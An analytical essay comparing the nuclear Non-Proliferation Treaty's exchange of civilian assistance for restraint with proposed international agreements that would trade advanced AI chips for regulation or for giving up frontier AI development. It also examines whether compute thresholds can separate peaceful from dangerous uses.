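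The agency had stopped helping with enrichment and reprocessing in 1977, so most of these projects involved work such as finding uranium or designing reactors. A former inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that the agency's projects had helped develop. Causation probably ran both ways. Fuel projects weakly predicted new weapons programmes three years later, which suggests that assistance sometimes encouraged them. They did not predict whether an existing programme would continue three years later, so governments already seeking weapons may simply have asked for more help. Projects of this kind made up less than 6 per cent of the agency's project spending in 2010, so the result is weak evidence against aid for medicine or farming.

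Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek weapons. He recorded for every country and year from 1954 to 2000 whether it had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing weapons the next year. The answer depended on what he counted as an energy programme:

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with one | Without one |
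|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The percentages imply only about fifteen new weapons programmes in some 6,200 country-years, so a single case can matter a great deal. Iran is one example. Work on its power reactor had already stopped when its weapons programme began, and the apparent effect in the second row is much weaker without it.

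Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and more able to build bombs. When Miller allowed for this, a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by an estimated 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A strong industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Of the countries that did pursue them, only Argentina already had a working power reactor when it began, and historians dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

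An energy programme did not clearly help countries succeed in acquiring weapons either. Of the countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme acquired them, as did three of the eight without one.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of technology. The risk looks greatest for technology close to producing bomb material and small for an ordinary power station. None of the studies shows that assistance made a country less likely to seek weapons, which is what the simplest version of the exchange would predict. But they don't rule out a subtler version, in which assistance adds some risk yet is still worthwhile because the prospect of it brings states into a treaty that then restrains them.

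### Whether the treaty restrained its members

Members of the treaty have sought weapons less often than non-members, but CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that this comparison is unreliable because states choose whether to join. A government with no interest in a bomb can sign without giving anything up, collect the benefits and please its allies. A government that wants a bomb may sign under pressure and then find that inspectors and the threat of sanctions hold it back. The treaty changes only the second government's behaviour, but both appear in the data as members without weapons. Nor can governments be relied on to reveal their motives, since one that wanted a bomb would have every reason to hide it.

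A later government may also inherit a promise it would never have made. It may stay in the treaty because leaving and expelling the inspectors would reveal its intentions. A benefit that persuaded one government to sign could therefore restrain its successors long after anyone had stopped caring about the benefit.

Researchers cannot assign treaty membership at random, and their results vary. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed thirteen quantitative studies in 2016. Six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

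Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to reduce the problem by matching. They used what was known about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year, and compared members with similar non-members in pairs. CSIS gives their estimates of the yearly probability of pursuing weapons as 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, a nearly sixfold difference.

Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can see, and the most important one, how much a government secretly wants the bomb, is among the hardest to observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, which makes it the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members. But membership brings inspections, the threat of punishment and some assurance about neighbouring states, as well as access to technology.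 Their estimate measures the combined effect, so it does not show which part of the treaty produced the restraint.

The suppliers' behaviour also raises doubts about whether they gave assistance in exchange for restraint. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little sign that concern about proliferation determined who received help. Fuhrmann argues that countries mostly used assistance for strategic ends. They helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies helped other democracies. A state could therefore receive a reactor because it opposed a supplier's enemy, whatever it had promised about weapons.

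### Egypt, Ukraine and the allies

Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981. The usual explanation is that it ratified because it wanted to buy power reactors from countries that would sell them only to full parties. If that is right, the case supports the exchange, because Miller counts Egypt among the countries that had pursued nuclear weapons without success. The prospect of access would have helped bring a state with real interest in a bomb under a binding promise not to acquire one.

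Access explains less about what Egypt did afterwards. By 2003 Egypt had still not begun building a power reactor, yet it remained in the treaty, so it did not stay because of the reactors. Its later complaints were about Israel's weapons. Sokolski noted in 2010 that Egypt would not ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests until Israel joined the NPT and gave up its arsenal.

Ukraine inherited power reactors and Soviet nuclear warheads when it became independent in 1991. Like Belarus and Kazakhstan, it gave up the warheads in return for economic and security assistance, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. Under a 1994 arrangement with Russia and the United States, Ukraine's compensation included fuel for its reactors.

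Here compensation and restraint were clearly linked. But Ukraine was trading warheads that were already on its territory, although Moscow controlled the launch codes, and most parties to the treaty had no warheads to trade. Fuel was also only one part of a package that included political assurances about Ukraine's borders. When Russia broke those assurances, first in 2014 and then with the full invasion of 2022, Ukraine could not take the warheads back. A state that gives up something it cannot recover in return for continuing benefits depends on the other side's good faith from then on.

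Alliances are a rival explanation for the restraint of many of the states that alarmed McNamara. The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly sponsored the treaty, also pressed their allies to stay non-nuclear. The United States offered protection in return, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. West Germany and Japan had both large nuclear industries and American protection, so their restraint is not clear evidence that access worked.

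Japan shows how hard it is to separate the effect of access from other causes of restraint. Miller attributes Japan's restraint partly to the American guarantee, public hostility to nuclear weapons and the norms spread by the treaty, but also to the nuclear industry itself. Nuclear trade had begun for other reasons, but it created a domestic group with an interest in restraint. Japan imports its uranium, and a weapons programme would probably have ended the supply. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a bomb because doing so might disrupt their plans for reprocessing fuel.

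Statistical studies have not established how much alliances mattered. Brown and Kaplow found that countries with a nuclear-armed ally were, if anything, slightly more likely to have a weapons programme. They suspected that a formal defence pact was a poor measure of how protected a government felt. The pattern could also arise because countries in danger seek both allies and weapons.

### India's 1974 test

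India's first nuclear device used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to operate. In Sokolski's view, the test programme violated India's promises not to misuse American and Canadian assistance.

India is the most direct example of peaceful assistance leading to a bomb. It is weaker evidence against the treaty's exchange, because India had refused to join and so had never promised under the treaty to forgo weapons. Its suppliers relied on a pledge about how India would use the technology, without inspections at the reactor to check whether India kept it. Miller's figures deliberately leave out research reactors, so the finding that power stations rarely lead to bombs does not apply to a reactor like CIRUS.

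Most suppliers responded by cutting India off from the civilian nuclear goods they controlled, but they could not take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned. The test also led them to attach stricter conditions to other sales. In 1974 exporters drew up a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under safeguards. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including any it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

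### What the suppliers gained

Miller thinks that an energy programme makes it technically easier but politically harder for a country to build nuclear weapons, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. It is politically harder because outsiders can see more of what the country is doing and have something they can take away from it.

A nuclear energy programme brings foreign contracts, visible sites and usually inspectors. Miller tested whether these expose secret weapons work by examining sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments when the country had an energy programme and in 51.5 per cent when it did not. The declassified assessments may be unrepresentative, since governments choose what to release.

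Closer attention did not make the assessments clearly more accurate, however. Analysts overestimated the weapons programme in 48.1 per cent of cases when there was an energy programme, compared with 15.2 per cent when there was not. Seeing inside the energy programme made them less likely to miss a weapons programme, but also more likely to exaggerate one. A restrained state has reason to worry about exaggeration, because a false alarm could lead to sanctions or worse.

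Governments can also escape the attention that nuclear trade attracts by staying out of it. Israel built its reactor and reprocessing plant secretly, with French help and without an energy programme as cover. Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed in the 1980s. In 1983 the CIA identified no Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, partly because it expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor first.

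Access also gave suppliers leverage. Countries that pursued weapons while running a nuclear energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years Miller examined, compared with 8.9 per cent for those without one. The threat of sanctions was serious because most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which few countries make. A country that loses its supplier must find another or start enriching uranium itself, which invites suspicion.

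Taiwan is the clearest example. It had begun a weapons programme and then, in the 1970s, a programme of power reactors that ran on American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to consider American demands over their nuclear activities, most favoured accepting them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States still had this leverage later, and Cleary notes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that a subsequent supply agreement required Taiwan to renounce making nuclear fuel at all.

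The United States and Canada put similar pressure on South Korea, threatening to withhold the reactors it wanted. Both of the governments under pressure abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on American military protection, which Washington threatened to reduce, so they stood to lose more than nuclear trade.

Sweden reached the same position almost by accident. Its government had planned its civilian programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons, but the heavy water for its reactors came from the United States on terms that discouraged military use. By 1963, Swedish officials had also concluded that reactors fuelled with American enriched uranium, which would come with inspections, would make more financial sense. The United States had kept the fuel cheap partly to encourage this choice.

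In all these cases the buyer was friendly to the United States, which Miller acknowledges makes them easy tests of his argument. The leverage failed elsewhere for reasons that had little to do with reactors. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up the bomb would not end sanctions, because the sanctions also targeted apartheid. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities. A threat to cut off supply works only if the buyer expects the supplier to carry it out, and to relent if the buyer complies.

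It also works only while buyers depend on the supplier. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry is weakening Washington's ability to use trade in this way.

The nuclear record therefore gives little support to the idea that access caused states to give up a bomb they wanted. Access more plausibly made restraint easier to accept. Brown and Kaplow report that developing countries demanded more IAEA assistance in the early 1970s to balance the agency's growing inspection role, and Egypt's ratification fits the same pattern. But nobody has measured how many governments would have refused the treaty without the assistance. The best evidence is that access gave suppliers leverage, though it comes from only a handful of countries. Suppliers had that leverage because a reactor, though hard to take away once built, needed new fuel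 every year or two.

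## Proposals for a similar bargain over AI chips

The proposals for AI count on a dependence like that of reactor owners on fuel, since a company that cannot buy each new generation of chips soon falls behind. Their authors disagree, however, about what suppliers should ask for in return. Three different exchanges appear in these texts, and some texts mix them:

- Chips for regulation. A state may buy advanced chips if it regulates the companies that use them. It can still build frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, under common safety rules.
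- Chips for not building frontier systems. A state gives up a class of AI development and in return may use chips, or AI services, for other purposes.
- Benefits for political alignment. A state receives chips or other benefits because it supports the supplier's side in a wider rivalry.

### Chips for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, formerly of the AI company OpenAI, takes its title from Eisenhower's speech. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a group whose members make three commitments.

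Under the first, safety regulation, each member would hold frontier AI on its territory to common standards covering only catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or AI agents that escape human control. Under the second, benefit sharing, the states that gain most from AI would help the others, especially poorer members. Under the third, non-proliferation, members would keep high-risk systems away from non-members through export controls and better protection of model weights.

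The commitments are meant to support one another. Benefit sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation, and non-proliferation stops outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. An international body would write standards for national governments to put into law, and could send inspectors. Members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering.

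O'Keefe sees two main weaknesses in his plan. It works best when private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith, but a government that wants the technology for its own security may regulate leniently or build it itself. A member could also accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them, much as India kept the plutonium from its Canadian reactor. O'Keefe wants benefits that are generous but of little use to a state that defects, and he admits nobody yet knows how to design them.

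*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, turns the same idea into an import rule. The proposal starts with national laws on frontier AI. An International AI Agency would then align these laws and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as supervise it. A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to cooperate with the agency.

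The agreement is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which ties nuclear exports to safeguards. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A compliant state could buy as many as it liked, and a state that had failed could try again. The rule would not cover ordinary chips. Belfield and others estimated in an earlier paper that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

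Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. A registry. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identity, and companies would report each transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Chain of custody. Records would show who was responsible for each chip, and auditors would make random physical checks. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would have to answer for it.
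3. Hardware features. A chip could help prove its location by how quickly it answered a signal. Other features could stop buyers from linking chips into large clusters, or disable a chip whose permit had lapsed.
4. Conditional access. Suppliers would withhold advanced chips from states outside the agency's system.

Only the fourth phase contains an exchange. The first three tighten the existing American export controls, whose main target is China. Belfield counts this as an advantage, because governments can strengthen the controls now and decide later whether to use them for a wider agreement. A buyer may object that suppliers would first perfect their ability to refuse access, and might then never provide what they promised.

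Belfield thinks the agreement needs active participation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the supply chain. Once they regulated their own companies, they would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that attracted business by having no rules. He expects the agreement to cause some of the same resentment as the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might object.

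A state that complied with the Secure Chips Agreement could still train frontier AI, so it would not be a restrained party in the sense used here. That could change if governments also adopted another of Belfield's ideas, a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies to carry out frontier training together. If other states had to leave such training to the partnership, they would be giving up frontier development, as well as accepting regulation, in exchange for chips.

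### Chips for not building frontier systems

Of the proposals, "NPT+" most closely copies the NPT's two classes of states. It appears in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). A few great powers would keep the most advanced AI, accept norms on its use and prevent its spread to others. The excluded states would receive economic compensation, but not necessarily chips. They might also use advanced AI remotely, by sending requests to a system that someone else controls. The paper also suggests tracking chips to limit large concentrations of them outside the major powers.

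The "+" refers to norms among the great powers that would govern use without restricting development. The main argument for this arrangement is historical. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. When states banned biological weapons, for example, the great powers already had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Non-proliferation is easier for great powers to accept because it protects their lead. It also needs less intrusive checks, since tracking goods across borders reveals less than inspecting what a rival does at home.

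According to the paper, such a regime could decay because excluded states would resent its economic cost and companies in the privileged states would want to sell to them. The great powers would also be tempted to overlook violations by their friends. Even a well-kept regime would be insufficient if each advance in AI brought new dangers, because the great powers would still be racing one another.

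That last danger is the starting point for *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Four researchers wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the NPT for a moratorium on dangerous AI. The 2025 proposal adds a much more detailed system of control.

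Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned AI training above a set amount of compute, as well as research that advanced AI towards superintelligence. Members would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, and the United States and China could also verify compliance independently. Non-members would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and ultimately action to disrupt a dangerous project.

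Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, members could keep using existing AI and develop safe, specialized applications such as self-driving cars. They also suggest attracting reluctant states with security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". But access is a secondary incentive. They expect most states to join out of fear of superintelligence and a wish for assurance that nobody else is building it. Ford similarly argued that states gain from the NPT mainly through their neighbours' restraint.

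*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further on access. Published alongside a book on the danger of superintelligence, it would allow only parties to the treaty to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who are also the five nuclear-weapon states, would hold permanent seats on the treaty's fifteen-member council. This would give them more influence than other parties, but it would not exempt them from the limits. The council could exempt particular activities, such as training medical AI, by a two-thirds vote.

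NPT+ rests on the view that the danger lies mainly in who has advanced AI, so a small group of responsible powers could contain it. The MIRI agreement treats building the technology as dangerous in itself, in which case exempting the most capable builders would defeat the purpose. The historical record suggests that NPT+ would be easier to agree on, but it doesn't show which agreement would be sufficient. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept the MIRI agreement.

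### Benefits for political alignment

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described a more openly political exchange in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, scale up AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy.

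Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. The comparison partly fits because Eisenhower's programme also served American interests in the Cold War. But Eisenhower asked recipients for restraint, whereas Amodei's coalition would at first ask for political support. It would demand restraint from its remaining adversaries only at the end, when isolation and military weakness had given them reason to stop competing and take the benefits.

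Amodei has since applied the same distinction to exports. According to The News' *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*, he favours building AI infrastructure in developing African countries while denying critical AI technology to authoritarian governments.

O'Keefe presents benefit sharing partly as a reward for regulation and partly as an alternative to Chinese development aid, and he leaves open whether only democracies could join. If access depended on a state's politics, neither friendly governments nor rivals would have much reason to regulate AI for the sake of chips, because a friendly government with weak rules might keep its chips and a rival with strict rules would get none.

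### Non-proliferation without an exchange

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows from nuclear policy but offers nothing in return to those denied chips. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Sellers would need licences that identified each chip and its recipient. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and a chip could disable itself if it detected tampering or an unauthorized border crossing.

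Terrorists cannot join a treaty, so the only option is to deny them access. Pariah states could conceivably agree to restraint in exchange for access, but the non-proliferation plan does not include such a bargain.

The great powers would instead restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one of them seemed close to dominating the rest through AI, its rivals would threaten cyberattacks on the project or, in extreme cases, the bombing of data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. This criticism applies most strongly to a moratorium without verification. The MIRI agreement includes extensive verification, though its members would still have to want the inspectors there.

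Hendrycks and colleagues expect some cooperation with China, based on common interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material, because loose uranium threatened both countries. They think Washington could similarly encourage Beijing to guard its own AI chips, which would not require either government to offer the other something in return.

### How the proposals compare with the treaty

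| Proposal | What states forgo | What they receive | Who checks | Who stays unrestrained | Where China stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Unregulated frontier AI | Access to frontier hardware and software, and a share of the benefits | An international body, fellow members and national intelligence services | Nobody entirely; members may build under common rules | Membership is an open question |
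| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Unregulated frontier AI | Permission to import advanced chips in quantity | An International AI Agency | Nobody entirely; compliant states may build | Could earn looser export controls |
| NPT+, from Emery-Xu and colleagues | Development of the most advanced AI | Economic benefits and possibly remote use of AI | Mainly the great powers, by tracking goods | A few great powers, subject to norms of use | Probably one of the great powers |
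| The MIRI agreement, from Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and some AI research | Existing AI, chips for permitted uses and security | Inspectors and national intelligence services | Nobody | Leads jointly with the United States and accepts the same limits |
| Amodei's democratic coalition | Political independence from the coalition; for adversaries, competition with it | Benefits of powerful AI | No specified body | The coalition | Denied chips, according to Amodei's later remarks |
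| Non-proliferation plan from Hendrycks and colleagues | Nothing by agreement; rogue actors lose access to chips | Nothing | Export officials, with help from features on the chips | Most states, though great powers may face sabotage | A rival that should guard its own chips |

Offering chips to states that agree not to build frontier systems most resembles the treaty's exchange, because non-nuclear-weapon states also renounce a class of activity. Neither version of this offer, NPT+ or the MIRI agreement, fully matches the treaty. NPT+ has recognized powers and restrained parties, but it offers the restrained parties mainly the products of AI, which is like supplying electricity instead of reactors. The MIRI agreement is closer to Article IV because it lets its members operate the technology themselves, but it has no recognized powers. It also restricts research, while Article IV protects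 peaceful nuclear research and encourages states to share scientific information.

A deal that trades chips for regulation resembles the treaty's export rule in Article III, but it has no equivalent of the promise in Article II not to acquire the weapon. More governments might accept such a deal because they would not have to give up frontier AI projects. Inspection would be harder, however, because inspectors would have to judge whether each project was safe enough, whereas a ban would only require them to find out whether it existed.

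Trading benefits for political alignment has no counterpart in the treaty's text, which binds the allies and enemies of its two main drafters on the same terms. It does resemble the favouritism Fuhrmann found in how suppliers chose whom to help in practice.

### Versions from 2026

Recent academic work has focused on enforcing restraint. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the mechanisms in eight proposed AI agreements, including MIRI's. Seven include a registry of chip locations. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and only MIRI's restricts non-members' use of cloud computing. Without restrictions like these, a state could get compute without joining, so the promise of access would give it little reason to join.

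*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could preserve the option of halting frontier development later. Like MIRI's, its plan would move large chip clusters into monitored data centres, ban certain training and allow inference on existing systems. If someone built a catastrophically dangerous model, according to the paper, inference would need monitoring too, even on small clusters that could run the model. A restrained party might therefore face increasing supervision of its permitted uses.

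Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, also published a three-step plan to curb AI development in September 2026, according to Chen's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others have made new commitments. Such commitments put the first burden on the companies that build frontier AI, whereas most of the chip proposals begin with conditions for buyers.

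The US government has attached conditions to chip sales. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved exports to China of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO slams US nod for Nvidia AI chip export to China*, an outside laboratory must test the chips before export, and China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers buy. The Independent's *AI boss says chip sales to China ‘like selling nuclear weapons’* reports that buyers must also show they have adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

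None of these conditions requires China to regulate frontier AI or to forgo building it. The ban on military use is more like the promise of peaceful use that Canada obtained from India for the CIRUS reactor. The administration argued the sales were strategically necessary, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said controlled sales could discourage Chinese companies such as Huawei from developing competing chips. The United States sold cheap reactor fuel to Sweden for a similar reason, so that Sweden would have less need to make its own.

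The decision also weakens the Secure Chips Agreement's assumption that the export controls would last, so that suppliers could later relax them in return for verified regulation. Belfield expected them to last because both American parties supported them. Washington has now relaxed them for other reasons, so it has less to offer China in such a deal. Amodei called the decision "crazy" and likened it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That comparison equates the chips with weapons, but the export rule distinguishes their civilian uses from their military ones.

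## Whether compute divides into peaceful and dangerous uses

An exchange of chips for restraint needs a line between what a buyer may do with the chips and what it gives up. Several proposals draw that line with a number, as the nuclear rules do. The nuclear numbers are more arbitrary than they look, but they regulate an activity that ends in a weapon anyone would recognize, while AI development has no obvious end point of that kind.

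### How sharp the nuclear line is

Most power reactors run on uranium that contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. The IAEA classes uranium below 20 per cent as low-enriched and uranium at or above 20 per cent as highly enriched. The amount of uranium a bomb needs rises gradually as enrichment falls, and at around 20 per cent it becomes too large for a practical weapon.

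The agency also uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium, enriched to up to 60 per cent, contained as much as 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. This threshold is also a convention that helps inspectors plan their work, and having only 24 kilograms does not show that a state's purposes are peaceful.

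Counting the atoms a plant removes gives only a rough idea of how much of the effort comes before the 20 per cent line. Engineers use a more exact measure, the unit of separative work. The standard formula assigns every kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work a plant does is the total value of its product and waste, minus the total value of what it started with. If a plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 units. The same formula gives the share of that work already done at each earlier level:

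| Enrichment | Uranium needed to make 1 kg at 90 per cent | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67 per cent, the cap in Iran's 2015 agreement | 26.6 kg | 64% |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 kg | 98% |

A country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done nearly two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and the 20 per cent line is only a point on a continuum. Highly enriched uranium also has uses besides bombs, such as fuel for some research reactors and submarines. But a nuclear explosive device has only one use. The treaty prohibits the device, and enrichment levels give warning that someone may be close to building one.

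A highly capable AI model has a wider set of likely uses than enriched uranium, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a note to their comparison of chips with uranium. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an attacker exploit them. If no finished object is distinctly dangerous, an agreement has to base its limits on something else, such as the chips, the cluster, the training run, the kind of computation, the user or the model's abilities.

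### Chips and clusters

A rule could cover only some types of chip, much as the nuclear suppliers' trigger list covers certain equipment. Exporters need such a list to know which shipments to track, but it is hard to decide which chips belong on it. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, plus other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose. They concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on speed, measured in H100-equivalents.

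A chip's speed does not show what it is being used for. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could read hospital scans by day and search foreign computer networks for weaknesses by night. Both jobs use the same chips, so a rule about chip types would permit both or forbid both.

A limit on cluster size has a better rationale, because nobody can train a very large model quickly on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would require chips to be in monitored facilities but exempt groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It uses the same limit and notes that it is twice what the accompanying book calls clearly safe.

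The limit works by making large training runs slow. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, six months to reach 10²³ and five years to reach 10²⁴. With 100,000 H100s, a run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. These times depend heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and faster 8-bit arithmetic, and calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

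A developer could try to evade the limit by linking many small clusters. The draft agreement therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. It limits memory as well as speed. The If Anyone Builds It draft also restricts research into training methods for scattered machines or consumer hardware.

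With these additions, cluster size is a workable way to decide whom to monitor, but it still does not separate peaceful from dangerous work. The hospital cluster is 125 times over the limit, and an inspector there would need some other rule to decide which of its two jobs could continue.

### The size of a training run

A compute threshold can also apply to a single training run, wherever it takes place. Governments have adopted some thresholds of this kind, and draft agreements contain stricter ones:

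| Training compute | Source of the threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI agreement | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose AI |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI agreement | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI agreement | Ban on new training runs |
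| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's 2025 frontier AI law | The developer has transparency duties |

None of the legal thresholds bans anything; regulators use them to decide where to look more closely. Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a developer can rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and that the 10²³ figure comes from non-binding guidelines and applies to models that generate language, images or video.

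Of the eight draft agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, four specify compute thresholds for banning training, and these differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The bans begin at 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI agreement, 10²⁵ in another proposal and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because it was slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the threshold by the middle of that year, so it marks a level they consider safe rather than one at which they expect danger.

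A numerical limit avoids the disputes about intent that the nuclear treaty's test of purpose caused over Iran. The MIRI agreement would presume that anyone who exceeded its limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The exact figure was arbitrary, but both governments could tell what the rule was.

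Counting training compute misses some dangers. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialized models, such as those for military applications, can be dangerous with little compute. A threshold would also miss the hospital cluster if both of its jobs used finished models, because neither job would involve training.

### Training and inference

Another possible rule would forbid large-scale training and permit inference, roughly as the MIRI agreement does. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips to help them tell the two apart, since training usually needs faster connections than inference.

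Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. By the usual approximation, a model needs about two FLOP per weight to produce a token (a fragment of a word) and about six per weight to train on one. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, inference takes 20 of every 26 FLOP, or 77 per cent.

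The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, which makes the classification clear when one developer does everything in one project. But a company could run a permitted service for months, save the results and train on them later. Inspectors would have seen ordinary inference, and only the smaller final step would look like training. The draft acknowledges a related problem with AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, whose development does not divide neatly into the modern stages of training and inference.

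Inference can also make a finished model more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods that use more compute after training to improve performance, such as letting a model work on a problem for longer. A count of training FLOP does not include this extra compute. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), experts disagree about whether thresholds should cover only the initial training or also later enhancement and inference. Including inference would catch more, but a popular, harmless chatbot could then pass the threshold just because many people used it.

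The distinction is still useful for large new models, whose initial training looks different from serving customers, but it is weaker for improvements to existing models.

### Civilian and military users

Export rules often depend on who will use a product. The American approval of H200 sales to China, for instance, forbids military use. Applied to the hospital cluster, this rule would permit the daytime work and forbid the night work, which is at least the intuitively right answer.

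Compute can be classified as peaceful or dangerous by its use only if someone knows what the chips are being used for at all hours. A medical company could own the chips and rent out spare capacity through an intermediary, and the same chips could change users in minutes. A promise about use does little to prevent a breach, as with India's pledge that the CIRUS reactor would be used for peaceful purposes.

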